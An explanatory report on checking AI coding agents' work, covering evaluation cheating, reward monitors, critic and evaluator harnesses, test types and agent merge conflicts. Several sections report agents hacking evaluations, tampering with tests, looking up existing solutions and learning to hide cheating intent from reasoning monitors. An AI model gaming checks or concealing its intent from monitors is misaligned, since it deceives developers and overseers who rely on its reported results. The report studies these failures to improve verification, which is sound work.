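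METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On tasks that take a person more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes these as runs in which the agent hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

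The 16% and the 13.8% aren't comparable, because METR's figure is a share of runs that seemed to succeed, while the SWE-Marathon figure is a share of all runs, most of which failed. METR's figure is more relevant to a developer who has a finished program and a passing test suite, though METR's tasks aren't a sample of ordinary work.

Cheating can make a model's abilities almost impossible to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

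None of these definitions requires the agent to intend to deceive. Britain's AI Security Institute makes the same point about its own use of the word "cheating" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer may not care much about the motive, because a broken compiler is useless either way. The motive matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that overlooked a combination of features may handle it correctly after a hint, while one that looked for a way around the tests may look for another.

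### Rewarding the tests in training

The four experiments in *The Verification Horizon* test different ways of rewarding a model during training. The Qwen Team judges each method by the three qualities it wants in a verifier: scalability, faithfulness to the user's intent, and robustness against a model that is learning to exploit the verifier.

For ordinary bug fixes and features, the reward came from running tests. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories, which could reveal the answer, and had cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. About 60% of Qwen-Turbo's training runs passed. Runs in which the agent tampered with the tests passed less often, at 47%, so tampering no longer helped. But runs in which the agent tracked down an existing solution passed 72% of the time. These were only 4.3% of all runs, though rewarding passes would encourage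 more of them.

The team therefore added a monitor that read the record of each run, including commands, files and network use, and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. Reviewers, themselves AI agents, kept looking for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table gives the averages on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result after training | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
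|---|---|---|
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor has the better result in the bottom row, although it solved far fewer tasks honestly. Its overall pass rate stayed high late in training while its honest pass rate fell sharply. One weakness of the experiment is that the same kind of monitor was used for both the penalty and the final count, so any shortcut it couldn't recognise would appear in the table as an honest pass.

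Tests are a poor measure of whether a web page looks right, so the team used AI judges with a scoring guide. When the judges saw only the code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code without making the pages better. A judge that clicked through the page in a real browser didn't reward length, and training with it gave better results. When the team used that judge to select training examples, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

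The most faithful reward came from users. The team collected about 125,000 sessions between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a model classify each reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 3.5% of replies were positive and 20% were negative. Training the model towards work that users had accepted and away from work they had rejected gave a score of 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for ordinary training on the same sessions. The engineers' complaints are also relevant to the intent view, since 57% were about mistakes in carrying out the work and 21% were about misunderstandings of the request.

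Whole programs did not have enough tests, so a second agent inspected them. At first it tended to read the code without running it. It sometimes repaired a program before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. As its instructions were rewritten, its success rate at picking the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, as judged by the original projects' tests. A further rewrite with many more rules lowered the rate to 59.6%. Even so, the programs this agent chose made better training material than programs chosen at random.

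Each design fixed a weakness of simpler checks, but none did well on all three qualities. The browser judge and the evaluating agent capture more of what people want than a test suite does, but they rely on a model's judgement. Users know what they want, but a company needs a large number of them and learns only from what they complain about. The experiments support the team's advice to combine several checks, but don't settle its larger claim that every fixed verifier eventually fails.

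Penalties can also teach a model to conceal cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* that when OpenAI penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. A monitor that searched the reasoning for admissions would have missed much of the cheating. They advise against putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning during training. Desai and colleagues cite this work to support the point that inspecting a run catches shortcuts that tests miss, but becomes less reliable once training optimises against the inspection.

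The Qwen monitor penalised actions, which is safer in one respect than penalising reasoning, because a model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning more easily than it can look up an answer without leaving a record. But the model is still under pressure to avoid the penalty and could learn a shortcut that the monitor's list doesn't cover, so the team kept updating the list.

### Whether hidden tests and better specifications are enough

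A supporter of delegation can reply that these are failures of testing. On this view, if developers hide some tests and write down what they want, cheating will no longer help agents pass, and developers will find unintentional gaps in the work. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning systems, distinguishes checks whose conditions don't capture the task from checks the agent can interfere with. Better specifications address the first problem, and hidden, protected tests mostly address the second.

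Hidden tests are good at detecting shortcuts. They exposed the table submitted as a compiler, and together with other safeguards they kept all 132 shortcuts in SWE-Marathon from scoring. But a developer whose agent has spent eight hours on a rejected shortcut still has no program. And if the developer keeps sending the agent back until the hidden tests pass, those tests gradually become another target for the agent.

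Zhao and colleagues took the opposite approach and showed the agent more tests, including combinations about as hard as the hidden ones. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 because the agent could see what it was getting wrong. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands. On several other tasks, it hardly changed. More tests help an agent that is able to do the work but lacks feedback, but they don't make up for a lack of skill.

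Better specifications would not have closed most of the gaps in SpecBench. The specification already called for every combination in the hidden tests, but the agents built something else. This weakens the reply, as well as the view that vague requests caused the gaps.

Even a large test suite can miss a requirement, as another compiler shows. Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, using a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs as tests, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents working alone. Half the hidden tests came from the collection it had already passed, which raised its hidden score. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. A compiler should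 reject these, but the collection checked only that valid programs ran correctly, so neither the agent nor its supervisors had a failing test to act on.

Mathematical proof is the most demanding version of the reply. A program verifier can prove that code meets a formal specification for every possible input, so an agent gains nothing by memorising a few. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training with rewards from such a verifier raised scores on new problems in the DafnyBench benchmark from 66.1% to 93.5%. The researchers still added an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier. A proof also covers only what the specification contains, so a formal description of valid C programs would have left the same gap as the test collection did.

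Code that passes every test may still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. In 2025, METR had an agent attempt a few real software tasks, and its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review (METR, *June–August 2025 progress report*, 2025). Agents that year were much weaker than today's, but extra hidden tests of the same kind would not reveal this shortcoming.

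The reply works best when an agent has many correct answers to check its work against. When Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines, it could compare its outputs with the original's, and it did nearly as well on the hidden tests as on the visible ones. In SpecBench, agents had a few dozen tests and a description. A large program therefore doesn't always produce a large gap between visible and hidden test scores, but a team building something new will usually be closer to SpecBench's situation than to gotree's.

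It's less clear whether better models will solve the problem. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, which supports delegating to them, but even the strongest had some. GPT-5.6 Sol was newer and more capable than any of those models, and METR caught it cheating at a record rate. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly it cheated, because OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's monitoring had picked up similar incidents. METR warns that if a later model cheats much less, it may have become more honest or may have learned to avoid detection, and an evaluation before release can't determine which.

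## Ways to build checking into the agent's workflow, and what they gain

Agents rarely check each edit unless prompted, so developers build checking into the harness. The harness can prompt the agent to test its work, send it back when it tries to finish, or pass the work to another model for review. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University and Alibaba compared 17 such designs. Review by a separate model gave the largest average gains and cost much less than telling the agent to find its own mistakes.

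### Seventeen designs compared

The designs fall into four layers, according to when they apply. Initial instructions in the prompt direct the agent, before work begins, to run what it builds, read the output and fix any faults. Reminders repeat these instructions during the run, either after each turn in which the agent edits a file or after every third turn, up to four times. Completion gates apply when the agent tries to finish. Some prompt it to reread or run its work, and others only send a message that the task isn't complete. In independent review, a second model, called the critic, starts with an empty context, tries out the program and reports any faults. The agent then gets one chance to repair them.

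The study tested the designs with seven models on selected tasks from two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three trials per task. The models were Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The study tested no Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less per token than six of the seven models. With no added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

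| Layer | Gain on Terminal-Bench, in points | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench Verified, in points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during work | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Gates that ask for another check | 0.7 to 4.8 | 1.13× for the best | −0.5 to 4.1 | 1.20× for the best |
| Gates that reject the work | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
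| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

Each range covers the results for the designs in that row, with each design's result averaged over the seven models. Costs are multiples of what the same models spent with no added checking, and they include running the critic and making any repairs.

Dividing cost by success rate gives the cost per solved task. On Terminal-Bench, the best critic design costs at most 7% more per solved task than no added checking, while the best rejecting gate costs at least 44% more. On SWE-bench Verified, the best critic design costs about 5% less per solved task, even at the top of its cost range.

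Rejecting gates create a lot of extra work because they give the agent nothing specific to fix. The gate tells the agent that an automated check found the task incomplete, but no check has taken place, and the agent gets this message even if its work is correct. The agent then typically takes another 12 to 19 steps. In 86–96% of runs where the message came from the user's side of the conversation, the agent changed files, which can break a correct solution. A critic, by contrast, names the requirement that failed and describes what happened when it ran the program.

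Even so, the best rejecting gate gained 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, almost as much as the best critic's 6.6. Agents could apparently find many of these faults themselves once a rejection indicated that there was something to find. This somewhat supports the delegation view, although the critic achieved a similar gain for about two-thirds of the price.

Instructions and reminders help most when an agent would otherwise skip a check or stop too soon. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to save a table of links between variables. Without instructions, it confirmed that the table had the right number of rows but missed that the links pointed the wrong way. When given instructions, it reread the rule about direction and corrected the table. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after writing a plan for a web server, but in a run with reminders it set up the server, requested pages from it and looked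 at the log.

The critic succeeded by trying cases that the agent had overlooked. It caught a date pattern that worked only when the date followed the network address, and a COBOL translation that mishandled negative results. Both times, the agent's own tests had passed, and the agent fixed the fault after seeing the critic's example. GLM-5.2's critic also correctly found that a program didn't clean up properly after a user cancelled it, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent had finished the repair.

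One extra solved run adds about 1.2 points to most models' Terminal-Bench scores, so a difference of a few points for a single model may be chance, though averages across models are steadier. The researchers tried to balance Terminal-Bench tasks that models usually solve, sometimes solve and usually fail, so a team whose agents already succeed at most of their work would probably gain less.

### Models that got worse

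Kimi K2.7 Code solved fewer Terminal-Bench tasks under ten of the 13 designs in which it checked its own work. Its score fell by 8.3 points when the instructions came in the user's message. It reached the completion gate in about half to two-thirds of its runs, probably because it often ran out of time. Extra testing may therefore have taken time it needed for the task. But with a critic, Kimi gained 13.8 to 20.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, more than any other model.

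Adding a check didn't help every model. Telling the agent to run its program before finishing raised Qwen3.8-Max's Terminal-Bench score by 12 points but lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Among the designs that used a critic to review the work, the one with the highest average on Terminal-Bench lowered GLM-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.4 points and DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 2.3.

Extra checking can also destroy finished work. While preparing another test, Qwen3.7-Max removed its deployment hook, the script that published its website. Zhang and colleagues' critic has less opportunity to do this, because its instructions forbid it from changing the agent's work and tell it to keep its own test files in a temporary folder.

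An instruction's position mattered as well as its wording. On both benchmarks, the initial instructions worked better in the system prompt, the standing text that a harness supplies before the user's request. Putting the reminders that follow edits in the user's message worked better on Terminal-Bench but worse on SWE-bench Verified. A prompt copied from another team's harness may not have the same effect, so a team needs to test it on its own tasks and model.

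### What a critic should see, and how often to use one

Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the task and the agent's changes, and gave others the full record of the run as well, including the agent's reasoning. The full record improved results on Terminal-Bench, had mixed results on SWE-bench Verified, and raised the critic's cost by 29–43%. It may also expose the critic to the agent's misreading of the task. The researchers recommend giving a critic only the task and the changes by default.

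They also asked people to compare finished games, drawings, spreadsheets and other visual work from 18 tasks. The raters saw two versions by the same model, one with added checking and one without, and didn't know which was which. Each method's score was the share of comparisons the checked version won minus the share it lost. Initial instructions and reminders each scored −3.2 points, and a gate that asked for an early recheck scored 2.7. The four critic designs scored between 13.2 and 23.8.

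Most of that last gain came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, whose scores with a critic ranged from 71 to 92 points, far above the other models'. Without it, the averages for the four designs would be about 4 to 13 points. Critics that saw only the changes helped all seven models, so the benefit is probably real, but a team using a different model shouldn't expect a gain as large as the overall average.

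Additional review brought smaller gains. On Terminal-Bench, one round with one critic gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per trial. A second round raised this to 65.6% at $0.61, and four rounds reached only 66.1% at $0.77. Four critics reviewing the same version reached 65.8% at $0.62. This cost less than four rounds because the agent received all the findings together and made one set of repairs. The effect of a second round varied by model. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by more than ten points but lowered Kimi's by about two.

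A model can finish these tasks in one session. Building a whole application takes longer, and a critic that checks only at the end may find that several hours of work rest on an early mistake.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, built the retro game tool that didn't respond to its players, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026). The tool was one of two results in a comparison described in *Harness design for long-running application development*. Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to a harness with three agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5.

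The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The specification describes the features and the overall design but leaves out most technical details, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them. The generator writes the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, checks what the program stores, and scores the result for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults to fix.

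Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator can object. They exchange files until they agree on what counts as done. The agreement for the level editor had 27 criteria. One required that dragging the mouse fill a rectangle with tiles, but the evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag. It also found that the program misread a request to reorder animation frames. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that this kind of fault had passed the unit tests.

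Rajasekaran separated the generator from the evaluator because Anthropic's agents graded their own work too generously, especially in design, where an agent could call a bland page polished and no test would show otherwise. The evaluator was also lenient at first and tested only the obvious paths, so Rajasekaran read its logs, found judgements that a person would dispute, and rewrote its instructions to correct them. Prabaker and Wilson, also at Anthropic, suggest that tuning a separate evaluator is easier than making the generator self-critical because finding fault takes less skill than building.

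The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The three-agent harness took six hours and cost $200, and Rajasekaran could play the resulting game, although a wall too high to jump blocked the way in one level. Each setup ran only once, the budgets were very different, and the planner had expanded the request to 16 features, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, the plan or the extra time. Prabaker presents the harness as an expensive experiment rather than a sensible default.

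When Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Rajasekaran tried to simplify the design. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse and didn't show which parts mattered, so Rajasekaran started removing them one at a time. Context resets had already been removed with Opus 4.5. Rajasekaran next removed the sprints, because Opus 4.6 could build for more than two hours without them, and moved the evaluator from the end of each sprint to the end of the build. The planner stayed because without it the generator started coding straight away and built fewer features.

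Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth using only when the model can't do a task reliably alone, and that it had become unnecessary overhead for easier tasks. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' results, since a stronger model might make fewer mistakes for a critic to find on the same tasks.

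*Harness design for long-running application development* also gives the cost of each phase of Opus 4.6's run building a browser-based music production program.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| Three inspections | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of repairs | 1 hour 13 minutes | $42.77 |
| Whole run | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

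The inspections took 8% of the money and the repairs took 34%, so a team that adds an evaluator to a large build needs to budget mainly for repairs. The repairs were needed because users couldn't move clips of music along the timeline after the first build, and the record button still didn't capture sound after the first repairs. The evaluator couldn't judge how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear. It could confirm that the program added a drum track, but people who listened to the music thought it was poor.

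More rounds didn't always produce a better result. In earlier experiments with web pages, the generator and evaluator went through 5 to 15 rounds, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version over the last one. Keeping every version is easy and lets a person go back to an earlier one.

### End-to-end, property and differential tests

Rerunning an evaluator after every small change is expensive, so it makes sense to turn as many of its findings as possible into ordinary tests, which cost almost nothing to repeat. Osmani, of the Claude Code team, recommends three kinds of test that depend less than usual on the examples an agent thinks of.

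An end-to-end test goes through a whole task as a user would. For an online shop, it might register a customer, put an item in the cart, pay and look for the confirmation page. A unit test of the payment code might report only a timeout after 30 seconds. The end-to-end test can provide a screenshot of a disabled "Place order" button and an error message saying that the payment form never loaded, so the agent knows where to look. Osmani acknowledges that these tests are slower and less reliable than unit tests, and suggests writing a few for the most important things users do.

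A property test checks a rule that should hold for every input, such as "an account balance never goes below zero". A testing library generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break the rule, and reduces any failing input to the simplest one that still fails. An agent's own examples might cover a deposit followed by a withdrawal, while the library might also generate a case where cancelling the deposit after the withdrawal leaves the account overdrawn. Other useful rules are that saving and reloading a file returns the original contents, and that running the same migration twice has the same effect as running it once.

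The rule used to check a program has to be strong enough to exclude wrong answers. Many agents in Hamdi and colleagues' finite-element study relied on properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program could also have. A stronger rule requires a fast function to return the same answers as a slow, simple version known to be correct, though somebody has to write the simple version.

A differential test gives an old system and its replacement the same inputs and compares their outputs. A company rewriting its payroll software could give both versions last month's timesheets and compare the payslips. Osmani recommends random inputs or a sample of real traffic, which will include combinations nobody would think to write down. The test should ignore differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, and the team should keep a list of intended changes. Without that list, an agent could easily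 restore an old bug to make the outputs match.

If a test sometimes fails when the code is correct, an agent can learn to rerun it instead of looking for a fault, and will do the same when the fault is real. An agent runs slow tests less often and makes more changes between runs, so it has more places to look when something breaks. Osmani suggests running the heavier tests before the agent commits its changes, which leaves the quick ones for after each edit.

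Anthropic also advises writing the test for a bug before asking for the fix, and blocking edits to test files while the agent works, so that the agent can't change the test to suit its code. For checks specific to a team, Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) recommends writing skills, which are instruction files that Claude Code loads when they are relevant. One of its examples rejects any database change that deletes a column without first providing for the data in it. Skills solve part of the problem of unwritten rules described under the intent view, because a team can write down a rule that a reviewer keeps repeating. The team still has to notice the repetition, and each extra check uses more tokens.

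Osmani reports that a separate grader, which compared Claude's work with a written scoring guide, improved task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal tests of generating structured files, so it doesn't measure coding or the three kinds of test. It is also a maximum, and Anthropic sells the grader. Still, it is close to the 9.5 points that Zhang and colleagues' best critic design gained on Terminal-Bench.

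The Claude Code team uses several of these checks together. When someone opens a pull request, agents look for bugs in parallel, and Osmani, Lunt and Wang say that other agents then vote on whether each finding is real. The vote matters because frequent false alarms waste the coding agent's time and may lead it to "fix" code that was right. A separate review looks for security problems. Just before the change joins the shared codebase, the tests run again on the latest version, in case somebody else's change has broken it.

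### The Verification Contract

All these methods need somebody to decide what to check. The Verification Contract is meant to settle this, and Sion and April want a person to approve it before coding starts. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees (claims that a test could disprove) and the evidence that would support each one.

Their sample contract is for a service that stores private documents. The requirement is that users can read only the documents they own. One guarantee is that no user's request returns another user's document, whether the request opens the document directly, searches for it or exports it. The evidence includes property tests on long sequences of requests and mutation testing, in which the verifier plants small faults in the program to see whether the tests detect them. For the code that controls access, the contract requires the tests to detect every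 planted fault.

When the work is done, an assurance report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. The report might show that payments worked in every test but that nobody tested simultaneous retries on several servers. The person deciding on the release can then accept that risk or ask for more evidence, a choice that a list of passed tests wouldn't have prompted.

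Sion and April tested whether an independent verifier writes better tests than the builder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, five times each, and wrote its own tests. Verifiers then wrote more tests, and the researchers ran each set on versions of the services containing 46 planted faults. Sion and April haven't tested the contract or the report. The verifiers received the specification directly, so the study offers no evidence that these documents help people make better decisions.

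| Who wrote the tests | Share of planted faults found |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 as the builder | 85.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh context | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh context | 85.1% |

The fresh Sonnet verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. For example, Sonnet as the builder had correctly tied each payment's identifier to the user rather than to a single login session, but only the verifier tested this. The verifier also had a larger budget, about 126,000 extra tokens per run. The researchers showed it small deliberate faults in the builder's program that its tests had missed, and it could add tests to catch them. These faults were separate from the 46 used for scoring. Some of the verifier's advantage may therefore come from extra effort rather than independence.

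GPT-5.5 added nothing overall, which suggests that a team can start with a fresh session of the model it already uses. The study doesn't rule out a benefit from using a second provider, because GPT-5.5 is five months older than Sonnet 5.5 and may be a weaker tester.

All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so in this study the better tests protected against future mistakes instead of improving the finished program. When the researchers used the fresh Sonnet verifier's tests as an automatic gate, they blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Many of those blocks came from a defect in the researchers' harness, which couldn't run one common kind of test and counted it as a failure. In one run, the builder identified the defect from the error messages and refused to change its code. With the defect corrected, the tests still blocked eight correct programs, because 0.7% of them were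 wrong and a single wrong test is enough to block a program.

The verifiers that read the specification before the code also found some gaps in it. For example, it didn't say whether a payment could have an empty identifier. None of them flagged the open question in Sion and April's sample contract, which is whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. The person approving a contract therefore has to look for missing questions as well as answer the listed ones.

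### What each method catches and misses

| Method | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and reminders | Faults in work the agent would have left untested | Cases the agent doesn't think of |
| Gates that reject the work | Faults the agent can find if it keeps looking | Errors it doesn't recognise as errors |
| A critic in a fresh context | Overlooked cases and unmet requirements | Misreadings it shares with the agent |
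| End-to-end tests | Parts that work separately but not together | Anything outside the chosen user tasks |
| Property tests | Unusual inputs and sequences | Wrong answers that still obey the rule |
| Differential tests | Unintended changes to old behaviour | Faults in new features, and bugs both versions share |
| Verification Contract (untested) | Requirements without enough evidence | Assumptions that nobody questions |

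Tests can catch Sion and April's double-payment fault, in which the agent mistakes a lost reply for a failed payment, only if they include a lost reply. An end-to-end test usually runs against an imitation of the payment company, and it will pass despite the fault if the imitation never loses a reply. A property test of the rule "one order never leads to two charges" can find the fault, but only if the test environment sometimes takes the money and drops the reply. A differential test can find it if the old system handled timeouts properly and the sample of traffic contains a timeout.

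A critic might account for the lost reply, or it might make the same assumption as the agent, since it reads the same ambiguous request. Zhang and colleagues tell their critic to work out the right answer from the task instead of following the agent's method and, before approving anything, to consider whether it has repeated the agent's mistake. These instructions should make the critic more careful, but they can't supply facts about how a particular payment company behaves.

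Sion and April's study doesn't show how often a fresh verifier repeats a builder's misreading, because its builder didn't misread anything. Hamdi and colleagues found shared errors in 28.5% of wrong submissions, but their agents wrote both the code and the expected answers. The rate for a separate critic is probably lower. That rate matters a good deal to a team that wants to replace human review with a second session of the same model.

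Zhang and colleagues also instruct their critic to withhold approval if a requirement is ambiguous and the agent may have chosen the wrong meaning. On a benchmark, the agent has no user to ask, so it must answer the objection by defending its first guess or making another. In a company, somebody usually knows what the requirement means, and a short question could avoid a round of repairs.

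## Merge conflicts and the decision to proceed, stop or ask

Some merge conflicts raise a question that only someone on the team can answer. Suppose an online shop retries a failed payment up to three times. One developer has an agent raise the limit to five, because customers with poor connections keep losing their orders. The same day, a colleague has another agent lower it to zero, because the payment company has started charging some customers twice. Each agent works on its own branch, a separate line of changes to the code, and each branch passes the tests.

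Git, the version-control system that most teams use, combines branches by comparing each branch's version of a file with the version both started from. If only one branch had changed the limit, Git would keep that change. Here both have, so Git writes 5 and 0 into the file between markers, and someone has to choose. The tests pass with either limit because they check only that the program copes with a failed payment. An agent that picks 5 may cause more double charges, one that picks 0 will lose orders, and a compromise of 2 could do both.

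### Changes that clash without a warning

Two changes can also clash without touching the same line. Suppose a function, "charge", takes an amount in dollars. One branch changes it to take cents and multiplies the amount by 100 everywhere the program already calls it. Another branch adds a gift-card page that calls the function with 20, meaning $20. The branches edit different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the merged program charges 20 cents for a $20 gift card.

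*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) calls this a semantic conflict, in which the combined program compiles but the two changes rely on contradictory assumptions. The clash over the retry limit is a textual conflict, which stops the merge. The paper also describes build conflicts, in which the merge succeeds but the program no longer compiles. This happens, for example, when one branch makes a function require an extra input and the other adds a call without it.

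A compiler catches the missing input but not the gift-card fault, because 20 is a valid number of dollars or cents. A test would catch the gift-card fault if it ran the new page with the real function and checked the amount. A test that replaced the function with a stand-in that still takes dollars would pass both before and after the merge.

### How often agents' changes conflict

Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same project. The same product wrote both pull requests in 99.5% of these overlapping pairs. To see how often such pairs conflict, the researchers replayed the merge in Git for one pair from each of 747 projects. They could test 716 of these pairs.

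| Who wrote the two pull requests | Pairs tested | Pairs that conflicted | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different agents | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

If five agents each have one pull request open, there are ten pairs of pull requests. At the lower rate, the team should expect about two of those pairs to conflict.

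The higher rate doesn't show that mixing suppliers causes conflicts. Only 122 of the projects had overlapping work by different agents, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Some of their developers may have given the same job to two agents to compare them, which would make conflicts likely. The figures also describe agents from 2025. Codex wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests, while Claude Code wrote only 459.

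Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicted files, while lists of the outside libraries a project uses made up only 3.9%. In 26.8% of the conflicts that Git reported, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted. In another 15.1%, both had created the same file with different contents. To resolve these conflicts, somebody has to decide whether the file should exist or which of two designs the project should follow, rather than just choose between two lines.

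A larger study, *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), tested each pull request against the project's main code instead of against another pull request. It replayed 107,026 merges and found conflicts in 27.67%. The rate for all agent pull requests is likely to be lower, because the sample contains only unmerged pull requests, some of which had probably sat untouched while the project moved on. About 10% of pull requests conflicted in the group with a median of two changed lines, compared with nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. An agent that tidies up code it wasn't asked to touch is therefore more likely to create conflicts for colleagues, even if every edit is an improvement.

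Both studies count only textual conflicts, which Git reports before they do any harm. Git had nothing to report in the gift-card conflict, so nobody would have pressed a button to resolve it. Semantic conflicts may well cause more trouble for a team that runs many agents at once, but these studies don't show how common they are.

### How well models resolve conflicts

*Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) contains 7,938 conflicts from 1,439 GitHub projects and the resolutions developers committed. Schesch and Ernst told each model to return the conflict unchanged if it was unsure or the intent was ambiguous. The table shows results for the Java conflicts. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of attempted resolutions that matched the developer's code.

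| Model | Same code as the developer | Different code | Left the conflict in place | Share of attempts that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 34.1% | 3.4% | 65% |
| LLMergeJ | 58.9% | 35.5% | 5.6% | 62% |
| o3 Pro | 54.3% | 35.1% | 10.6% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.2% | 27.6% | 21.2% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 39.7% | 17.9% | 42.4% | 69% |

Code that differs from the reference isn't always wrong, since two programmers can get the same behaviour in different ways, but the models don't seem to leave mainly the hard conflicts unresolved. Grok 4 left about 12 times as many conflicts unresolved as Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the merges it did attempt matched the reference only slightly more often. If it had left mainly the hard ones, its match rate should have been much higher. Grok 4 may have been worse at merging, or it may have left many conflicts that it could have resolved, and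 the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Schesch and Ernst argue that a wrong resolution is worse than an unresolved conflict. If a wrong resolution does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, a model has to be right in two-thirds of its attempts to be worth using. They conclude that no model meets this threshold, but in their Java results Grok 4, the most cautious of the five models, just meets it. None of the six models they tested on all 11 languages does.

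LLMergeJ shows how training can discourage a model from leaving a merge conflict unresolved when it is uncertain. Schesch and Ernst built this small model and trained it with reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point for matching the developer's text exactly, 0.5 for the same code in different formatting, 0.1 for leaving the conflict and nothing for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore had a higher expected score than leaving the conflict whenever the chance of an exact match was above 10%. The model left only 5.6% of conflicts, as these rewards would lead us to expect. If it had lost 2 points for a wrong answer, guessing would have had the higher expected score only when that chance was above 70%. Any agent has the same incentive to guess if its training scores a wrong answer no lower than an unfinished one.

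These were 2025 models, and each saw only a snippet of code with at most 20 lines on either side. The snippet for the retry limit would contain a 5 and a 0 but not the reasons for them. A coding agent can look beyond the snippet, but it doesn't always. In *Resolving merge / rebase conflicts seems incorrect*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both made the same mistake when they first tried to resolve a conflict. They had apparently looked only at the conflict and not at the recent changes that led to it. Both did much better after further conversation, and the user suspected that the problem lay in Cursor's built-in instructions rather than the models.

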